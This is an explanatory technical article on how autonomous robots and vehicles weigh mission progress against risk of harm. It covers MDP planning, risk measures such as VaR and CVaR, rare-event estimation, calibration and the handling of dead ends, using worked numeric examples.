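# Choosing actions under a safety limit: how autonomous systems trade mission progress against risk

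## What the system must choose, and what it must weigh

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal people have given it. Examples include robotaxis, delivery drones, warehouse robots and planetary rovers. Each must complete its task without injuring anyone. These two demands are usually compatible, since avoiding collisions generally helps the machine finish its task, but they conflict when the faster or more reliable way to the goal is also more dangerous. There is no time to discuss the choice at that point, so designers must decide beforehand how much progress the machine should give up for a given gain in safety. They express this trade-off using probabilities and penalties.

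### States, actions and policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes repeated choices and came out of operations research in the 1950s. A state describes everything in the present situation that affects what happens next. For a robot on a pavement, that means its position and speed and those of the people nearby. In each state, the system chooses from a set of actions. Each action has a cost and leads to the next state with known probabilities. Some papers use a reward instead, which is a cost with the sign reversed. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

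When a problem is small enough to list every state, a single equation does most of the work. Write J(s) for the lowest expected cost of finishing from state s, C(s, a) for the cost of action a in that state, and T(s, a, s′) for the probability that the action leads to state s′. Then

J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · J(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The cost of finishing from here is the cost of the best next action plus the average cost of finishing from wherever that action leads. A computer can start from any guess for J and apply the equation to every state again and again until the numbers settle. There is a catch. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, point out that the basic algorithms fail to converge unless some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, and few real machines enjoy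 that luxury.

In *TASC*, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) treat a service robot crossing a crowded room as an MDP. Their policy receives 127 numbers at each step. Seven describe the robot, including its distance and direction to the goal, its speeds and its size. Each of up to 15 pedestrians adds eight more, including position, velocity and an estimate of the time left before a collision. The action is a forward speed of up to one metre per second and a turning rate. The robot cannot reverse because its sensors face forward. The room has too many possible states to list, so Malmir and colleagues trained a neural network by trial and error in 10,000 simulated rooms at once.

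They also added random errors to the pedestrian positions that the network receives, because a real robot seldom knows its state exactly. Where the gaps in its knowledge matter, modellers turn to the partially observable MDP (POMDP). Here the system gets observations that give only probabilistic evidence about the state, and it holds a probability distribution over the possible states, its belief. Suppose a robot comes up to a parked van and starts with a 10 per cent chance that someone is standing behind it. Its microphone picks up footsteps in 80 per cent of cases when a person is there and in 5 per cent of cases when nobody is. (The numbers are invented.) If it now picks up footsteps, the chance that a person is there rises to

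0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64.

A policy for a POMDP maps beliefs to actions, so some actions are worth taking purely for the information they provide. Slowing down to look around the van delays progress toward the goal, but it may still be the best action.

### Hazard, harm and risk

The remaining terms come from safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, uses a very similar definition of risk. For a planner, risk is a number that summarises how likely and how severe harm would be if the system took a given action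 or followed a given policy.

A heavy robot rolling down a pavement is a hazard at any hour, but the risk is lower at midnight than at noon because there are fewer people for it to hit. ISO/IEC divide the probability of harm into how exposed people are to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and how far anyone can avoid or limit the harm once the event begins. A designer can improve any of these by routing the robot away from a school gate, fitting better brakes, or capping its speed so that people have time to step aside.

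ISO also has a much wider definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Wang and Chapman (2021) adopt it in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a survey of control methods, where it suits their aim of covering overflowing sewers, cancer treatment and colliding vehicles with the same mathematics. Under this definition, a late parcel is a risk, and so is an injured pedestrian. This is a drawback for anyone who has to weigh one against the other, because "risk" then refers to both sides of the trade-off, which the narrower definition keeps separate.

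ISO/IEC's narrower definition of safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A machine can meet this definition and still hurt someone. The tolerable level depends on society's current values, and sensors can't measure it, so people have to specify it. *Defining required behaviour*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, therefore puts this work at the start of a safety case. Developers identify the hazards, then the robot behaviour that would be hazardous, then the safety requirements. The ISO/IEC definitions date from 2014 and are still in use. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements them for settings where people and machines reduce risk together.

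### Harm, arrival and cost

Three quantities describe how a policy is likely to turn out: the probability of harm, the probability of reaching the goal, and the time, energy or other resources used to get there. They are easy to confuse, but avoiding harm is different from reaching the goal. A parked robot may be safe but make no progress, and a robot with a wheel stuck in a drain has failed at its job without hurting anyone.

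Kolobov and colleagues define two of the three. The cost of a policy from a given state is the expected total of the costs it incurs from there. Its goal probability is the chance that it ever reaches the goal. A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. Their examples include a fatal accident on Mount Everest and a missed concert in another city. Both have a goal probability of zero, but Kolobov and colleagues give them different penalties, infinite for the accident and the value of a ticket for the missed concert. This works when every dead end in a problem is of one kind. A delivery robot can encounter both kinds on the same street, and a single figure for "failure" then does not show how many of the failures put somebody in hospital.

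The remedy is to state the quantities separately. One specification that Wang and Chapman list requires a system to stay within a given region with probability at least 0.9 and to eventually reach a target with probability at least 0.8. If the region is the set of states in which nobody gets hurt, the first number is a safety requirement and the second is a mission requirement. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) similarly distinguishes safety from success. Its guarantee for a rover is that, given a complete planner, every run ends either with the goal verified or in a certified hold, which is a safe ending but not a success.

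Researchers who study robots in crowds have had to make the same separation because of the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot finds no motion that it rates as safe and gets stuck among the people around it. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits failures into collisions and timeouts, with a time limit of three times what a straight walk to the goal would take. It also records how often the robot's speed drops to zero. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) attributes most timeouts to freezing and adds that putting safety first often makes a robot overcautious and inefficient. Its average time covers only successful trips, so a robot that gives up on every difficult crossing can still have an excellent average.

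In 30,000 simulated episodes, Malmir and colleagues found that the service robot ran out of time in fewer than 0.5 per cent at every crowd size they tried. By that measure it rarely froze, but it collided with a pedestrian in 4.5 per cent of episodes with five people in the room, and in 17.4 per cent with ten. The reward probably explains part of this. The robot earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 50 for hitting a person, hitting a wall or running out of time. It also lost smaller amounts for coming close to people, which discouraged collisions, and ten pedestrians would crowd any robot in a room ten metres square. Still, Malmir and colleagues acknowledge that giving collisions and lateness the same penalty reduced safety.

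### A delivery robot with four options

In an invented example, a robot has to carry a parcel across town. It can take a short route through a busy street, take a long route round it, wait in a shelter until the street empties, or stop for good. Every trip ends in one of three ways: somebody gets hurt, the parcel arrives with nobody hurt, or the robot is stranded with nobody hurt, so the three probabilities in each row add up to one. The minutes are for a trip that goes to plan.

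| Option | Minutes | P(harm) | P(goal) | P(stranded, nobody hurt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Long route | 25 | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| Wait in a shelter, then go | 40 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.059 |
| Stop for good | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.9995 |

The figures are large to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and no operator would run a robot that hurt someone on one trip in fifty. The example also assumes that injuries would be equally severe in every row, so the harm column can be used as a measure of risk. If the short route could cause broken legs and the long route only bruises, the difference in risk would be greater than the column shows.

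Each option beats every other on at least one column, so none is best on all of them and the designer cannot rule any out as plainly inferior. The short route has the highest chance of delivery and the highest chance of harm. Stopping for good has the lowest chance of harm and takes no time, so a planner that minimised only time would never send the robot out. Even stopping has some chance of harm, since a robot parked on a pavement can trip a passer-by or force a wheelchair user into the road. ISO/IEC ask, in general terms, that a measure against one risk should not create another that is intolerable.

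Merging harm and stranding into one failure rate makes matters worse. The short route fails on 3 per cent of trips, the long route on 5, waiting on 6 and stopping on all of them. This order is the exact reverse of the order by harm, so the short route ranks best even though it injures people most often. Expected cost in the textbook sense doesn't help either. Under the usual convention, a policy that may never reach the goal has infinite expected cost, and all four options would tie because none is certain to reach it.

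Over 1,000 trips, switching from the short route to the long one prevents 18 injuries and loses 20 deliveries, a little over one delivery per injury prevented. Waiting in the shelter prevents one more injury and loses ten more deliveries. Stopping completely prevents another half an injury, on average, and loses the remaining 940 deliveries, or 1,880 per injury prevented. The long route also takes 15 minutes more per trip than the short one, and waiting adds another 15. Somebody has to decide how many deliveries and how much time to give up to prevent an injury, because the table doesn't settle that.

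### From the table to an action

Getting from such a table to an action takes five steps. First, the system estimates the risk of each available action, because on a real street the harm column isn't given and must be built from sensors, forecasts and models that may be wrong. Second, it checks mission reachability, which means whether it can still reach the goal from its present state, and with what probability. Third, it applies a selection rule that combines the columns and picks a row. The rule might set a limit on risk or rank safety strictly above the mission, and different rules can pick different rows. Fourth, while the robot moves, a safety function may override the plan and substitute its own action, for example when a child steps off the kerb. Fifth, if no acceptable option remains, the system falls back on a response prepared for that case.

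A real machine may run these steps in another order. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a method for driving past areas hidden from the car's sensors, in which the fallback comes first. At each step the car looks for a hopeful plan that would still leave it a safe trajectory one step later, wherever other road users might be by then. It follows that plan if it finds one, and otherwise drives the safe trajectory it worked out a step earlier. The safety guarantee depends on the car starting in a safe state and never underestimating where the others could be. In practice the method assumes that they follow the traffic rules, which is a strong assumption on city streets.

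The fallback is also easy to leave out of an evaluation. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of planning with learned models of the world, recommends that any test of such a planner report the policy the planner uses when no candidate meets the constraint. The obvious fallback for the delivery robot is to abandon the parcel (the bottom row of the table), which still hurts someone once in 2,000 times.

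## Estimating the risk of each available action

A real robot has to estimate the harm of each available action itself, often many times a second. Its designers list the hazards beforehand. The robot then predicts what could happen after each action, assigns a severity to each bad outcome, and summarizes the range of outcomes as a number that a selection rule can use.

### From hazards to possible losses

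A machine can estimate the risk only of events in its model, so its estimates depend on the list of hazards it is given. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, gives the example of a car airbag, which can fail to inflate in a crash or inflate without one. Failing to inflate matters only in a collision, while inflating without one hurts the occupant at any time and also distracts a human driver. The designer therefore needs a table of hazards against situations, and a complex machine needs many such tables. Gleirscher expects engineers to fill them in at design time and the machine to reassess some of the entries as it operates.

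The prediction step has to allow for other people doing different things. Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, describe a driving system that gives each detected road user a probability of really being there and several possible paths over the next few seconds. For a candidate action c, the probability of no collision is

P(c) = Π over i of [ (1 − eᵢ) + eᵢ · Σ over m of wᵢₘ · s(c, i, m) ]

where eᵢ is the probability that road user i exists, wᵢₘ is the probability that they take path m, and s(c, i, m) is 1 if the action avoids that path and 0 if it does not. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a car's sensors give a 90 per cent chance that a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and a 20 per cent chance that, if there, she steps out. At the present speed the car would hit her if she did. Her factor in the product is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. If there is also a cyclist who certainly exists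 and has a 5 per cent chance of swerving into the car's path, the product is 0.82 × 0.95 = 0.78, and the risk of a collision is 22 per cent. If the car slows enough to stop for the pedestrian, her factor rises to 1 and the risk falls to 5 per cent.

Multiplying the factors treats road users as independent, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation, since people on a road react to each other. The predictions also get worse quickly. Even the best predicted path was off by half a metre on average over the first two seconds and by two metres at four seconds, which is more than half a lane's width.

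A collision probability treats a scraped bumper and a crushed door alike. To separate them, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as the expected severity of a collision:

R = ∫ s(θ, v₁, v₂) · p(z) dz

The integral runs over every state z in which the two vehicles overlap, and p is the probability density of that state. The severity s depends on the angle θ between the vehicles and on their speeds. Tolksdorf and colleagues divide each vehicle into sections, such as front, middle and rear, and give each pair of sections its own severity function, because accident research links injuries to the point of impact. If severity is the same everywhere, the formula gives the probability of collision multiplied by a constant.

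The integral rarely has an exact solution. Monte Carlo sampling can estimate it by simulating many random futures and counting those that end in a collision, but this is slow. Tolksdorf and colleagues instead cover each vehicle with overlapping circles that extend slightly beyond its edges. This speeds up the calculation and can only raise the estimated collision probability. The method still relies on a correct distribution for the other vehicle's position, heading and speed, and it assumes that the car's own motion is known exactly.

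### Reducing the losses to one number

X denotes the loss that an action might cause, measured on some scale of severity. Expected severity is one of several summaries of X, four of which are common.

- The expected loss is the average, E[X] = Σ pᵢ · xᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of loss xᵢ.
- The worst case is the largest loss that has any chance of happening.
- Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest number z for which P(X ≤ z) ≥ α. At the 95 per cent level, it is a loss that the outcome will stay at or below at least 95 per cent of the time.
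- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. As a formula, it is the minimum over c of c + E[max(X − c, 0)] / (1 − α).

VaR and CVaR come from finance. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) surveys their use in robots. It labels levels by the size of the tail, so the 95 per cent level here is 0.05 in its notation.

The four summaries can give very different comparisons of the same two actions. For example, one action might always cause a loss of 1, while another has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100 and otherwise causes none.

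| Summary | Certain loss of 1 | 1% chance of losing 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case | 1 | 100 |
| VaR at 95% | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR at 95% | 1 | 20 |

Both actions have an expected loss of 1, so expected loss doesn't distinguish between them. The gamble has the lower VaR at the 95 per cent level because it loses nothing 99 per cent of the time. Its CVaR is the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of cases. The loss is 100 in one percentage point of these and 0 in the other four, so the CVaR is (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = 20.

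The popular shortcut of defining CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR gives the wrong answer here. The gamble's VaR is 0 and no outcome is below 0, so the shortcut averages every outcome and gives 1. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) explain in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that the shortcut works for smooth distributions but fails when a lump of probability sits across the cut-off. The lump then has to be split, as the 99 per cent chance of no loss was split above. Lumps are normal in safety problems, where most trips end with no harm.

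Suppose that every injury in the delivery robot's table counts as a loss of 100. The worst case is then 100 for all four options, including stopping for good, so it cannot rank them. VaR at 95 per cent is 0 for all four, because even the short route hurts someone on only 2 per cent of trips. CVaR separates the options, at 40, 4, 2 and 1, but each figure is 20 times the expected loss, and CVaR adds information to the expected loss only when severities differ.

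VaR can also hide risk when a machine faces several hazards at once and each is checked separately. If two independent hazards each have a 4 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100, each has a VaR of 0 at the 95 per cent level. Together they have a 7.8 per cent chance of causing at least one such loss, so their joint VaR is 100. CVaR doesn't have this weakness, because the CVaR of combined losses is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs.

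CVaR's drawback is that it depends entirely on the part of the distribution that people know least about. If the true chance of losing 100 is 2 per cent instead of 1, the gamble's CVaR doubles to 40, while its VaR stays at 0. Sarykalin and colleagues therefore regard VaR's insensitivity to extreme losses as an advantage when the model of those losses is poor. That may suit an investor who can recover from a bad year, but it is harder to defend when the extreme loss is a death. Using the worst case avoids probabilities, but Wang and Chapman consider it suitable only when engineers can confidently bound the possible disturbances, the bounds don't shift unexpectedly, and the resulting policy isn't too cautious to use.

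The way a controller summarises risk can change how well a robot performs. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, simulated a robot arm putting an object into a partly filled slot whose position was uncertain. For each candidate movement, the controller simulated many possible slot positions and averaged the worst outcomes. When it averaged only the most extreme outcomes, the arm succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts and made no unwanted contact. When it averaged nearly all of them, the arm succeeded in 55 per cent and made unwanted contact in some attempts. Enwerem and colleagues note that the safety constraint in their theory is no longer guaranteed when the controller uses a finite number of samples.

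A CVaR estimate from a finite sample can be far off. In 100 simulated runs of the gamble, there is a 37 per cent chance that the loss of 100 never occurs, which makes the estimate 0. There is another 37 per cent chance that it occurs once, which gives the correct value of 20. Otherwise the estimate is 40 or more.

### Why rare events defeat sampling

A 1 per cent chance of failure is very high by the standards of safety engineering. *Safe Multi-objective Planning With A Posteriori Preferences* (Eastwood, Alexander and Kelly, 2016) cites IEC 61508, a standard that grades safety components by failure rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a system makes one decision an hour, failures at these rates would occur once in every 100,000 to one billion simulated decisions, which is more than any planner can run before it has to act. Seeing no failures proves little, because n runs without one show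 only that the failure probability is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 10 per cent takes around 100 million runs.

Eastwood and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a four-by-four grid. A robot has to get from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff in between, and on the sloping squares above the cliff it may slip down one square. When the chance of slipping was one half, 100,000 simulated runs were enough for the planner to find a sensible route. They then cut the chance of slipping to one in a million and set the acceptable risk of falling at one in 100 million. The simulated runs now had at most a one-in-ten chance of including even one slip. The planner picked the shortest route, along the cliff edge, where the risk of falling was at least 100 times the limit.

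Importance sampling is the usual statistical remedy. The simulation makes failures artificially common and then gives each one less weight. On the cliff, an engineer could raise the slip probability from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 and count each slip as 10⁻⁵ of a slip. A thousand runs would then produce about 100 slips, and 100 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 gives the correct probability of 10⁻⁶. This is easy when one random event causes the failure. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) explains that the technique does not carry over directly to long sequences of decisions, because the set of possible trajectories is too complicated to describe with a simple distribution and the standard weights need the probability density of a whole trajectory, which cannot be calculated. The paper instead trains a second policy to steer the simulation towards failures, an approach better suited to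 testing before deployment than to making decisions on the road.

### Separate risk models, switched on by mode

Eastwood and colleagues instead take rare events out of the simulation and use three kinds of model. The process model describes the whole task and lets the planner compare routes by time and cost. The mode model tracks what kind of operation the system is performing. Each risk model covers one hazard and is active only in certain modes. For example, a delivery robot might have a traffic risk model that switches on when the robot starts to cross a road and a crushing risk model that switches on when the robot is in a lift.

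A risk model contains the hazardous states, the observations that give evidence about them, the probabilities that connect the two, and a severity for each state. It makes no decisions. The system updates it by direct calculation, much like the earlier calculation of the chance that somebody was standing behind the van, so the system correctly weighs a one-in-a-million hazard even if it never appears in a simulated run. In the cliff example, the planner checks each action against the risk model before simulating it. With the model, the robot stayed one row further from the edge, where it would have to slip twice to fall. The probability of that is about one in a trillion.

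This arrangement is safe only if three conditions hold. The mode model must be acceptably accurate, because a mistake about the mode leaves the right risk model inactive. The risk model's values must never be lower than the true risk. Both models must also be consistent with the process model. The process model itself can be rough, since errors in it waste time or money but don't hide a hazard.

The conditions are hard to meet. Eastwood and colleagues leave open how to build a risk model that is valid for a real application, and in the cliff problem they already knew the true slip probability. It is also unclear what a risk model should contain when it switches on. It could start from a fixed assumption tied to the change of mode, as theirs did, or from the sensor history up to that point. They also suggest starting it in a special state of uncertainty that pushes the planner to take new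 readings.

### Estimating risk during operation

Traditional safety engineering assesses most risks by assuming the worst before the machine is put into use. If the brakes might be worn and the road might be wet, the machine always drives as if both were true. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, propose doing part of the assessment while the machine is running. The machine monitors its surroundings and its own condition, estimates the current risk and what it can still do about it, plans accordingly, acts, and repeats the cycle. A robot that detects good brakes and a dry road may then go faster, and it slows down when either changes.

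The method covers external risk factors, such as a child near the kerb, and internal ones, such as a failing sensor. These factors interact. For example, a camera with a short range is a bigger problem beside a school than in an empty car park. Schneider and colleagues consider it insufficient to use simple physical measures, such as the time left before a collision at present speeds, because these leave out how people respond to one another. They list two open problems, which are choosing the risk factors to include and combining them into a boundary between safe and unsafe.

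Gleirscher's risk structures organise risk factors, each of which sorts the machine's possible states into safe, risky and unlabelled. Events that move the machine into a risky state are called endangerments, and events that bring it back are called mitigations. Engineers can combine factors and work out how one hazard depends on another. The framework is mainly qualitative, though, so they would need to add probabilities to estimate each action's risk of harm.

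A designer must treat unlabelled states either as allowed until somebody identifies a danger or as forbidden until somebody shows they are safe. Gleirscher concentrates on the permissive option because the strict one may initially rule out everything the machine could do. But the permissive option is hard to reconcile with the rule that risk estimates be exact or pessimistic, because it assigns no risk to hazards nobody thought of.

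### When perception or the model is wrong

The same happens when the sensors miss someone. An undetected pedestrian contributes no factor to the product that Li and colleagues use, so the estimate is the same as if the pedestrian were absent. They tested this in 72 simulated scenarios by removing pedestrians from the car's own sensor data. With only that data, the car collided in 50 scenarios. It collided in 19 when it also received detections from roadside sensors, compared with 17 when its own sensors were intact. The second source of information helped far more than a better calculation could have, but most streets have no roadside sensors.

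A machine can also watch for signs that its perception is unreliable. *ReSonAte* (2021) uses the output of monitors that flag sensor data unlike anything in the training set to estimate risk. Excluding the time the monitors need, the calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for control systems with deadlines in the tens of milliseconds.

Even with perfect detection, the model of the hazard can be wrong. In *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, Wolf (2024) describes an automated car that keeps a safe distance from the car in front. The lead car swerves at the last moment around a broken-down truck, leaving the automated car far too close to the truck. Its distance had been safe only with respect to the lead car, the one vehicle it was considering. In Wolf's other example, an off-road vehicle climbing a slope brakes for an obstacle, loses its grip and starts to slide, and may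 roll over. Hitting the obstacle might have been less harmful, but a system that counts only collisions can't make that comparison. Engineers could add both cases to the model, but Wolf argues that there will always be others. He doesn't test a remedy.

The direct way to check a risk estimate is to compare it with what happens. A system is well calibrated if, when it predicts a 10 per cent risk, harm follows 10 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues checked this in two simulated towns they had not used to train their predictor. When it predicted a 35 per cent risk of collision, collisions followed in 24 per cent of cases, so its estimate erred on the cautious side.

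Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, found errors in the other direction. They simulated a small robot driving down a corridor among pedestrians, and deliberately understated or overstated the uncertainty about the robot's position and where the pedestrians would go. The table shows the results for the most crowded corridor. Predicted risk is the average predicted chance of a collision at the next time step.

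| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about own position | Predicted risk | Time steps in collision | Runs reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understated | Understated | 0.09% | 4.82% | 87.72% |
| Understated | Overstated | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47.25% |
| Overstated | Understated | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95.41% |
| Overstated | Overstated | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67.33% |

Predicted risk was too low in every row, by a factor of 2.5 to more than 100. Part of the gap may arise because the prediction covers a square 0.8 metres across, while the collision count includes any moment when a person is within 0.8 metres of the robot, an area about three times as large. This difference can't account for the gap in the rows where the robot understated its uncertainty about pedestrians.

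Surprisingly, overstating both uncertainties (bottom row) halved the predicted risk compared with overstating only the pedestrians' uncertainty, and the robot sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 metres per second. Serfling and colleagues call this probability dilution. If a robot knows that a person is somewhere within four square metres and its path covers one of them, the chance of a collision is 25 per cent. If it assumes that the person could be anywhere within 40 square metres, the chance drops to 2.5 per cent, even though the person hasn't moved. Engineers who want a pessimistic estimate therefore have to be careful about what they exaggerate. Enlarging the vehicle's outline, as Tolksdorf and colleagues do, can only increase the collision probability, but widening the uncertainty may lower it.

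Such errors can also be hard to detect from calibration scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With both uncertainties understated, the robot scored 0.047. Predicting zero risk at every step would have scored about 0.048, so the robot's predictions were nearly worthless despite the low score. Log loss, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, was 1.04 in that case and 0.13 for the best of the four settings.

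Both sets of measurements come from simulation and cover collisions that happen in at least a few per cent of time steps. The same check is not feasible at the failure rates in IEC 61508, because a component that fails once in a billion hours would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before failing. The failure rate in the risk model therefore has to come from engineering analysis and tests of the component's parts.

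## Working out whether the goal can still be reached

Besides the risk of each action, the planner needs a measure of whether it can still reach the goal from its current state. Planning researchers use P*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s under any policy.

### The highest achievable goal probability

The equation for P*(s) resembles the one for expected cost:

P*(s) = 1 if s is a goal state

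P*(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · P*(s′) otherwise

P*(s) is the highest chance of reaching the goal from state s under any policy. It equals the average of the chances from the states the best action could lead to, weighted by how likely each state is, and it ignores costs. At a dead end, such as a safe stop that the vehicle cannot leave, P*(s) is 0. Kolobov and colleagues interpret 1 − P*(s) as the smallest chance of reaching a dead end that any policy can achieve.

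Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction (an invented example). If it drops off the kerb, it reaches the customer with probability 0.8 and otherwise tips over for good. If it takes the ramp, it always reaches a gate, from which it reaches the customer with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets stuck for good. The computer starts with 1 for the customer's door and 0 everywhere else, then uses value iteration, sweeping through the states as it would for expected cost. After the first sweep the gate has 0.9 and the junction 0.8, because the gate still had 0 when the computer calculated the ramp's value. In the second sweep the junction rises to 0.9. Further sweeps change nothing, so the robot should take the ramp.

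P*(s) has no deadline, so a delivery counts as a success however late the parcel arrives. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) adds a deadline by making the time already spent part of the state. In its example, a commuter wants to be at work within 40 minutes. Driving has the lowest average time, 33 minutes, but takes 71 in heavy traffic. The train gets the commuter there in time with probability 0.99, since it is punctual nine times in ten and a delayed train still comes within three minutes nine times in ten. A designer could treat battery charge the same way, though the model grows with every minute or unit of charge it has to track.

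### Why loops create false solutions

If the robot can also wait at the junction, which doesn't change its situation, the junction's equation becomes P = max(0.8, 0.9, P). Every number from 0.9 to 1 satisfies this equation. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains that the smallest solution, here 0.9, is the right one. A computer that starts from an estimate of 0 finds it, but one that starts from 1 stays at 1. Waiting then looks like the best action, so the robot stays at the junction for ever while its calculated chance of delivery remains 100 per cent.

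Starting from 0 avoids this error but gives no reliable signal of when to stop. For example, a stiff door might open on 0.05 per cent of attempts, jam permanently on another 0.05 per cent, and otherwise not move. The robot can keep trying, so its true chance of getting through is one half. But the first sweep only raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0005, so a program that stops once the values change by less than 0.001 would stop there and report that the robot has almost no chance.

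Interval iteration deals with this by running a second series of sweeps downwards from 1 and stopping when the two series are close together. For the door, the gap shrinks below 0.01 after about 4,600 sweeps. But the second series starts from the same value that went wrong at the junction. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) attributes this problem to end components, which are sets of states and actions that the system can stay within for ever. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) fixes it by replacing each end component with a single state that keeps only the actions leading out. At the junction, this removes waiting and leaves 0.9 as the only solution.

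The algorithm by Kolobov and colleagues runs until the values settle, looks for traps among the actions that seem best, changes the values if it finds one, and starts again. Even with the traps removed, the proof that interval iteration converges assumes exact arithmetic. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) warns that the guarantee doesn't hold for the rounded numbers that computers normally use.

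### Three kinds of problem with dead ends

Once a planner can find the dead ends, it needs a rule for comparing policies that might end in one. Kolobov and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the mildest, dead ends exist, but at least one policy is certain to reach the goal from a known starting point. An example is a rover with a cliff on its map and a safe way round it. The best policy is the one with the lowest expected cost among those certain to reach the goal. Plain value iteration still fails, because it updates every state, including the bottom of the cliff, where the expected cost grows without limit. Search methods that explore outwards from the start can still work, because they drop the routes that lead to a dead end as its estimated cost rises.

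In the other two cases, no policy is certain to avoid a dead end. The designer can put a finite penalty D on reaching one, as with the missed concert, or treat the penalty as infinite, as with the fatal climb.

A finite penalty sounds simple. The robot pays D when it enters a dead end, and the planner minimises expected cost as usual. But consider a state with only one action, which costs e(D + 1), reaches the goal with probability e and otherwise leads to a dead end. Its expected cost is

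e(D + 1) + (1 − e) · D = D + e.

That is more than D, the cost of already being in a dead end. With D = 100 and e = 0.1, the action costs 10.1 and the robot incurs the penalty nine times in ten, so the expected cost is 100.1. A planner that minimises expected cost would therefore send the robot to a state with no chance of delivery rather than one with a 10 per cent chance. Raising D to 200 fixes the problem for this state, whose expected cost becomes 190.1. But the same problem then occurs in any state where a last 10 per cent chance costs 20.1, so no finite value of D removes it everywhere.

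Kolobov and colleagues repair it by letting the robot give up. Whenever the expected cost of carrying on reaches D, the robot pays D and stops:

J(s) = min { D, min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · J(s′) ] }

No state can now have a higher cost than a dead end. In the example, the robot accepts a cost of 100 and gives up its 10 per cent chance of reaching the goal. Capping the cost this way is mathematically the same as giving every state an extra action that ends the task at a cost of D. Since the task can then always end, the standard algorithms work again.

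The repair suits cases like a late parcel or a concert, where D is what success is worth. It assumes that the robot can give up anywhere, which is harder for a drone over a lake than for a robot on a pavement. Two actions can also have the same expected cost but very different chances of success. In another of their examples, D is 4. One action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, and another costs 3 and always reaches it. Both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner may pick either.

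### Goal probability first, cost second

When the penalty is infinite, expected cost can't separate the policies. Kolobov and colleagues instead maximise the probability of reaching the goal, and use cost only to choose among the policies that achieve this maximum. The calculation has two stages. The computer first finds P*(s) and discards every action that falls short of it. It then removes the dead ends and multiplies each remaining transition probability by P*(s′)/P*(s), which gives the probabilities as they look among trips that succeed. The ordinary cost equation, applied to this reduced model, finds the cheapest policy. (A large enough finite penalty leads to the same policies.)

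On 21 benchmark problems, this took at least ten times as long as solving the version with a finite penalty. The gap was widest when the goal was reachable with certainty. The algorithm doesn't assume the goal is reachable, so it had to prove this by examining every reachable state and action.

Putting the probability of reaching the goal first does not always lead to the safest choice. In the delivery robot's table, the robot would take the short route under this rule, which is the most dangerous of the four options. The rule protects people only when most dead ends are accidents, as they are on Everest.

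The second stage is odd too, because it ignores the cost of failed trips. In 2017, Trevizan and Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed a different criterion, minimum cost given maximum probability. Otsubo (2024) explains in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* that this criterion also counts the cost of a failed trip up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable.

| | Cost when it succeeds | Cost when it fails | Average over successes | Average over all trips |
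|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 109 |
| Policy B | 12 | 5 | 12 | 11.3 |

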